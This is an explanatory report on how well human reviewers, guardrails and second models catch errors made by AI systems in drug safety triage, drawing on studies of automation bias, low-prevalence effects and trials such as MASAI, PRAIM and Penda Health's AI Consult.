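A guardrail might prevent the triage system from filing a report as non-serious without human review if the text contains "ward", "hospital" or "died". This would catch the report about the woman who ended up on the ward, however confident the system was. It would also stop a report in which a patient writes that her husband died years ago, so reviewers would have to read some irrelevant cases. For a system that writes case summaries, software could compare the drug names and dates in the summary with those in the original report. If the summary named a medicine that the report did not,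 the software would hold the summary for a person to correct.

CIOMS lists guardrails among its precautions against invented information, citing *The need for guardrails with large language models* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2025). It also lists retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. However, a guardrail that only checks that the cited documents exist would pass an answer that exaggerates their contents.

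Rules protect only against mistakes that someone foresaw. The list of words above would miss a patient who wrote "they kept me in overnight". Ready-made software may not catch such cases either. *Safeguarding large language models* compares six guardrail packages and reports that all six can deal with invented information to some extent, but only one can handle inputs unlike those the model learned from. Developers may have added more functions since then.

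A guardrail that works well with one model may work less well with another. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026), a study of rule-based supervision of clinical language models, finds that the remaining risk depends on both the model and how an organisation deploys it. It adds that most existing safety tests cover only one model and one way of deploying it. A department that changes its model should therefore test its guardrails again, even if nobody has edited the rules.

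There is still little evidence on how much guardrails reduce errors in routine drug safety work. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, groups together six studies on guardrails, help with documentation and similar support. These studies often examine how to build a language model into a safer workflow, which can help a department design one but doesn't show how many errors will remain. According to the review, narrow tasks such as detecting labelling errors are a more practical starting point than drug safety reasoning without human involvement, partly because people can check the results against clear reference standards.

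### A second model as checker

A department could also run a second model on every report and send people the cases where the two disagree. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel as one form of "AI-assisted human oversight". How much this helps depends on how often the second model makes the same mistakes as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

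In the example, the first model misses 40 of the 2,000 serious reports. Suppose the second model misses 5% of serious reports overall and wrongly flags 5% of non-serious ones. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the first model's, it would miss two of those 40 and flag the other 38. But some reports are hard for any model, for instance because the patient describes a hospital stay in unusual words. The second model might then miss 20 of the 40 while still missing only 5% of serious reports overall.

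The department can't tell these situations apart by counting disagreements, because the totals are too close. In either case the second model also flags about 380 non-serious reports in the pile, so people read 418 reports if the errors are unrelated and 400 if they overlap. If reviewers catch 70% of the missed serious reports they read, about 13 misses would remain if the errors are unrelated and 26 if they overlap. To find out which situation it is in, the department has to run the second model on serious reports that the first one is known to have missed. These are rare, so it should save every one that turns up during full review.

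Models from different developers can have similar weaknesses. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites tests by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million requests to electronic health record systems and frequently failed to detect that patients' identities did not match. The models may have failed on different requests, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second model will notice what the first missed. Shared training data can also cause shared errors. If two triage models learned from old cases in which staff had underrated over-the-counter medicines, they would probably give the same wrong label.

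### Saving time and missing disasters

The case for checking less is strongest where people now do a lot of repetitive work. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK write in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* that teams still screen the medical literature largely by hand and that language models can reduce this effort. Flanagan reports that IQVIA's system reduced the need for manual review of call centre transcripts by 81%. CIOMS points out that people make mistakes too, and that an AI system can create more work than it saves if staff spend too long checking its output. In the triage example, full review corrects seven more labels than reviewing only the least confident fifth, but takes about 204 more hours. An assessor might protect more patients by spending those hours on possible signals.

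The main objection is that good average performance is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. CIOMS uses the term "black swan" for disasters such as the late detection of an unexpected danger, and cites Kjoersvik and Bate's *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance* (2022), which discusses them. Suppose a system contributes to such a disaster once every ten years on average. A twelve-month trial has about a 90% chance of ending without one, so a perfect record would provide almost no reassurance.

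A new danger also produces few reports at first. Suppose a new tablet causes a dangerous heart rhythm, and the first three patients taken to hospital with it write only that they had a "funny turn" and "ended up on the ward". The system confidently labels all three reports non-serious. If reviewers read every report and have a 70% chance of catching each mistake, the chance that they miss all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. If they read a random 10% of reports, it is 0.93³, or about 80%. If they read only the fifth of reports with the least confident labels, they will see none of the three.

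The 3% is probably too optimistic, however. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to overlook errors they rarely encounter, and someone who has read hundreds of correct labels in a row may not notice a strange one. Full review also adds less protection when a new danger appears in an ordinary report. If doctors write that they admitted the patients to hospital, the system can recognise the cases as serious even though nobody has yet linked the tablet to heart trouble. And a mislabelled report remains in the database, where the statistical search can still count it. The objection is stronger for literature screening or call transcripts, because a case that the software rejects there may never enter the database.

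Supporters of less checking also have to show how the company will use the time saved. Patients may benefit if assessors spend it investigating signals, but if the company employs fewer people instead, it keeps the savings while patients bear the added risk.

A department can cut most of its checking and still have people read all the reports where a mistake could matter most. Suppose 5% of the non-serious pile, or 382 reports, concern new medicines. If people read all of these, the least confident fifth of the pile and a random sample of 200 others, they read at most 2,110 reports a month, which takes about 70 hours. They would then read all three reports about the new tablet, as they would under full review. But if reports about a contaminated batch of an older medicine were confidently mislabelled, they would reach a reviewer only through a guardrail or the random sample.

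## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The worked examples so far assume that reviewers correct 70% of the missed serious reports they read. To measure a real catch rate, researchers plant errors in a system's output, give it to reviewers, and count how many they correct. In several experiments with doctors, the catch rate was well below 70%.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

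| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column effectively shows how often radiologists caught the system's mistakes. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced ones five or six. The very experienced were also less biased by suggested ratings that were too high, scoring 1.2 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 4.0 for the inexperienced.

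The experiment compared radiologists' ratings after correct and wrong suggestions but did not test them without suggestions, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate in any case. It also does not show whether radiologists do better with such a system than without it, which depends on how often the system is right.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have fully protected the very experienced group, unlike the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but nine readers are too few to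 show that it generally does.

A study can easily overstate the AI's influence if it doesn't compare reviewers' answers with and without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have given the same wrong answer on their own.

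### Wrong answers from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from following an AI system's mistakes. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the model.

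Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the faulty-set group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases that contained errors (2 × 76.1% − 90.5%). The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because all the participants had taken it, but it does show that faulty advice still misled physicians who had this training.

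An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to checking a case report, because the reviewers corrected AI-drafted text. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

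Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits. At least four others must have edited the draft without adequately fixing the error, so an edit doesn't prove that a physician reviewed the draft carefully.

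*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how many errors people catch when they review medical text. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, so it is easier to notice than a missing fact. The range also shows that a department can't assume its reviewers are equally good at finding errors.

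### Why people accept a wrong answer

**Automation bias** is easiest to see in a task that people can do well on their own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 university students to classify tissue images for an invented disease. The students only had to judge whether each image had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images. It was wrong about the ten images with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and right about the rest.

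Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten images. They misclassified only 5% of the images with the opposite proportions, which should be about as hard to judge but came with correct advice. They also made more errors on the ten images in the second half of the task than in the first. Afterwards they estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%, so they had accepted many of its mistakes despite knowing that it made some.

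After the researchers switched the AI off, these students still misclassified 19% of new images of the same kind. A case handler who checks a system's labels for months might similarly pick up its mistakes and repeat them when working without it.

**Anchoring** means that a person who sees an answer first adjusts it too little. If the screen already says "non-serious", the case handler may look for reasons to keep the label instead of asking what happened to the patient. People can still be swayed after forming their own opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed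 only how confident they were, the usual reason was trust in the AI. If the AI is wrong, a reviewer who does this becomes more certain of a mistake without having looked at the image again.

**Fluent but invented text** may mislead reviewers because people associate good writing with knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. The trial by Qazi and colleagues does not settle this, because both groups read fluent text. A direct test would show reviewers the same errors in polished and in clumsy prose.

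**Time pressure** favours approval, because accepting a label takes one click, while changing it requires the reviewer to find a reason in the report. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves. These users receive so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to them. However, haste can't explain every missed error. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice. That trial did not vary the time allowed, so it does not show how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

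### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

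Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among specialists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Other differences between a busy clinic and a research session may explain part of the gap.

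The mammography experiments on AI resemble the research session more than the clinic in how often cancer appears. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of images with and without cancer in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of how radiologists respond to AI and to a high prevalence of cancer.

Part of the low-prevalence effect is reasonable behaviour. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should change a label when

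prior odds of an error × strength of the evidence > cost of a wrong change / cost of a missed error

The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence occurs when the label is wrong than when it is right. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had 12 wrong suggestions and 28 correct ones, so the prior odds that a suggestion was wrong were about 1 to 2.3. The non-serious pile in the triage example has 40 wrong labels and 7,600 correct ones, or odds of 1 to 190. If each kind of reviewer mistake is as harmful in the pile as in the experiment, the reviewer of the pile needs evidence about 80 times as strong before changing a label. Evidence as weak as an ambiguous phrase like "kept me in for a bit" might justify a change in the experiment but not in the pile.

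A more accurate system can make its reviewer less effective. As errors become rarer, the reviewer has less reason to doubt any label and gets less practice at recognising a wrong one. Checking also saves less time on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a financial summary that takes 27 minutes to check, where a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check is then worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the summaries (27/600) contain an error. In the study's test of this task, an AI reviewer checked more when it was told that errors were more common, though not exactly as the theory predicted. This result is not direct evidence about how people review.

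Suppose a new version of the triage system halves the number of serious reports it misses, from 40 to 20. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the missed reports, six will remain after review, compared with 12 before. But if the reviewer comes to trust the new version and catches only 30%, 14 will remain, two more than before the upgrade. This upgrade helps only if the reviewer catches more than 40%. These catch rates are invented, and a larger improvement could make up for even a complete loss of attention. If the new version missed fewer than 12 reports, the department would do better than before even without a reviewer.

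### Which remedies help?

**Judging a case before seeing the AI's output** should reduce anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on a nutrition task. These reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst.

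In the triage example, a reviewer of the non-serious pile already knows what the system decided. To hide the label, the department would have to mix in the 2,360 reports that the system flagged as serious. The reviewer would then read 10,000 reports, which would add about 79 hours a month at two minutes per report. But one report in five would be serious, so the reviewer would no longer be looking for something rare. Medical assessors read the flagged reports anyway, so some of the extra hours might replace existing work. The evidence for this arrangement comes from experiments in other fields, so a department should try it on a small scale first.

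**Showing sources** lets a reviewer check an answer, but does not ensure that the reviewer will. The clinicians who had the source document beside them still missed about half of the omissions. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations of how an AI reached its answer reduced over-reliance, and others in which they increased it. Reading sources and explanations also takes time, which reduces the saving from using AI.

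**Showing uncertainty** has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

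The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light relies on assessments from other models, and when those models make the same mistake as the first, a green light could make a reviewer less careful. Each case also requires three more model assessments.

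**Warnings** take almost no effort to give. In the experiment with tissue images, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The first group caught 87% of the AI's mistakes, the second 80% and the third 71%. The only clear statistical difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of the task. Stating the error rate instead of the accuracy is sensible, but this experiment does not prove that the wording matters.

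In a second experiment, a general warning without a percentage also reduced the students' tendency to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, students who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than students who worked without AI. Clinicians may be no less susceptible. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning at login probably loses its effect with repetition, although the experiments could not test that because the students attended only a single session.

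In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested other measures, such as teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test either one.

**Planted errors** address the low-prevalence effect. Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then shows screeners whether they found them. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers carry them, and their employer can measure how many they catch.

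Experiments support part of this approach. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. People missed fewer after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues repeated the test with 125 newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The screeners found more of the rare threats after such a burst than before it. The study does not show how long the benefit lasts.

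A drug safety department could test a reviewer by planting old serious reports falsely labeled "non-serious". It would need about 360 planted reports a month, which take 12 hours to read, to raise the share of wrong labels from 0.5% to 5%. If the reviewer caught 70% of them, the department would know the catch rate to within about five percentage points. With 50 planted reports, the reading would take less than two hours, but the margin would widen to about 13 points and wrong labels would remain almost as rare as before.

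The planted reports have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or the department will measure how well its reviewers catch easy ones. It must also remove every planted report before it reaches a regulator or the search for safety signals. The department should tell staff that it plants errors, because a secret test could damage their trust in their managers.

**A checklist of facts** might help catch omissions. Fox and colleagues tested language models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI output. Eight versions of the checker could often tell a note with a false statement from a correct one, but did little better than chance at detecting a missing fact. They improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive method found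 37% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

A different version, tried on notes from three commercial products, flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which earlier checks had found no problem. A department that used it would have to review many more notes and would still miss nearly half of those with omissions. A human reviewer could use the same method by writing down the dates, drugs and outcome from the original letter before reading the AI's summary. This experiment did not test whether that helps reviewers catch more mistakes, and the extra step would use some of the time the summary saves.

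### Rejecting correct output

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. It occurred in the mammography experiment: when the system suggested the correct rating, radiologists gave a different one about one time in five.

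*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians sometimes dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use a system. In some studies, their trust collapsed after they saw the system make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. A department that shows its staff examples of the system's errors should therefore also tell them how often it makes them.

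This matters in the triage example because nearly all the labels in the non-serious pile are correct. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 7,600 correct labels, there would be 76 false alarms and 28 real corrections, so only about a quarter of the changes would be improvements. The department may accept the false alarms, because sending a non-serious report early does less harm than sending a serious one late, but 76 extra reports would need urgent medical assessment every month.

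Each remedy therefore needs to be measured on both wrong and correct output. Suppose a new review screen raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%, but also raises the share of correct labels that the reviewer changes from 1% to 2%. Each month, the department would correct four more missed serious reports and create 76 more false alarms. The veterinary radiologists who judged first showed a similar trade-off. The warnings in the tissue experiment did not seem to make students reject correct advice, perhaps because the students could easily tell which advice was right.

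### Do the results apply to drug safety staff?

The participants in these experiments were radiologists, other doctors, students and airport screeners, so the results do not measure how often drug safety staff catch errors. The examples in the CIOMS report do not measure this either. CIOMS expects the translators who check machine translations to notice any failure, but gives no measurement, and the company that tested GPT-4 for extraction counted the corrections people made but not the errors they missed. The 70% in the triage example is therefore still an assumption. Similarly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so its advice to them relies on evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

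Drug safety staff may well do better than the doctors did. The law defines what counts as a serious reaction, and a case handler can often decide by finding one fact, such as a night in hospital. A BI-RADS rating or a diagnosis leaves more room for doubt. Case handlers who check an extracted date against a letter also have the correct answer in front of them. Judging whether a medicine caused a reaction is more like diagnosis, so the trial by Qazi and colleagues is a better guide to that work.

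The rarity of errors suggests the opposite. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, 22% of the draft replies and 17% of the tissue images, compared with 0.5% of the labels in the non-serious pile. The doctors also knew they were in a study, and they reviewed a few dozen items at most. A case handler may review hundreds a day, day after day, with gradual effects on skill that wouldn't show up in a single session.

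The experiments are therefore good evidence that trained professionals often accept wrong output, but they don't show what share of errors a particular drug safety department's reviewers will catch. The department needs that figure for its calculations and can measure it by planting errors in its own reports. It should test each task separately, because a reviewer who reliably notices a wrong date may still accept a wrong judgement about causality.

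## When do people and AI together do better?

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people do when an AI system is wrong. In ordinary use the system is usually right, so people who miss many of its mistakes may do better with it than without it. Suppose inexperienced radiologists rate 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion is right and 20% when it is wrong, roughly as in the mammography experiment described above. If they would rate 60% correctly on their own, the AI improves their accuracy when more than two-thirds of its suggestions are right.

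### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

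Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, allows comparison of experiments that used different scores. By this measure, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), a small effect. The comparison with people alone matters most where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to software. The other comparison shows whether working together loses some of the better one's performance.

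The sign of the second result depended on who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
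| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a person keeps an answer when the AI agrees, and otherwise chooses between the two answers:

team accuracy = P(both right) + *q* × P(only one right)

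*q* is how often the person chooses the right answer when only one of them has it. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, both would be right about 59% of the bird images and only one about 36%. To reach 90% together, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of those disagreements. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives about 60%. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of the hotel review disagreements, so the participants' own judgement made the result worse.

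This is awkward for human review, since people usually adopt a system because it is good at the task. AI has also improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks may now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

Results also differed significantly by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The trial described earlier, in which physicians did better with a traffic light beside each recommendation, suggests that some displays may still help.

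In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, and these showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. The results also varied widely, and laboratory tasks may not represent how organisations set up real work.

A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, separates tasks in which a system flags something in an image from open-ended clinical reasoning, without calculating a new average. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

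### Breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which takes a lot of time in countries short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could make some of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

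In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but it could not clear a woman or recall her for further tests. If it failed to process an examination, two radiologists read it as usual.

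Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without these marks. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which gave the software considerable influence over decisions about that group. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read images alone.

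*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

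| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether doing fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target.

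The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41), so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a text from *The Lancet*, still presents the 12% as a reduction the trial found.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the calculation counts only interval cancers as misses. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had only found at screening 11 cancers that would otherwise have been interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 77%. The rest of the increase comes from 65 additional cancers that had no counterpart in the other group by the end of follow-up. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier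 may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women received treatment they didn't need. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which is the stricter of the two questions that Vaccaro and colleagues asked. It does show whether a screening programme can replace many of its second readings with software, which is a more practical question.

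*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI software could neither clear nor recall anyone. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for about 1.5% of examinations that it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist first read one of these without further help and saw nothing suspicious, an alert showed the location of the finding, and the radiologist could change the assessment or reject the alert.

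Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but this assumes that the other radiologist would not have flagged them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts concerned real cancers, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

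In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal, which made the women in the AI group look healthier than the others. The raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and Eisemann and colleagues reached the larger difference by giving more weight to comparable examinations. Several alternative analyses supported their result, but it depends more on statistical assumptions than MASAI's does, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

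They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer readings and recalled 15% fewer women than in the control group, while still finding 16.7% more cancers. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the normal-tagged examinations would have gone undetected. The calculation uses past decisions, and without data on interval cancers it can't show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

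A third arrangement hides the AI's answer from radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this design in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. The software could therefore send cases to the conference without influencing the radiologists' first reading. According to Eisemann and colleagues, AI and one radiologist in that study found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls.

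### Primary care in Nairobi

Primary care is much broader than looking for one disease in one kind of image. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat everything from fevers to high blood pressure. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the tool returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before changing the plan or leaving it as it is. The tool cannot prescribe, diagnose or block a decision.

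*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits.

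The physicians rated clinicians' notes, which a tool that prompts for missing details can improve more than it improves the care. Of the patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% based on the physicians' ratings and 22% based on ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

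Access to the tool was not enough to change what clinicians did. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. They often ignored correct advice. After the new version launched, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, for whom the software ran silently.

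Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to help their colleagues, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool often responded too slowly to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The share of unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the difference in errors between the two groups grew. The share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, perhaps because clinicians had learned what would trigger one.

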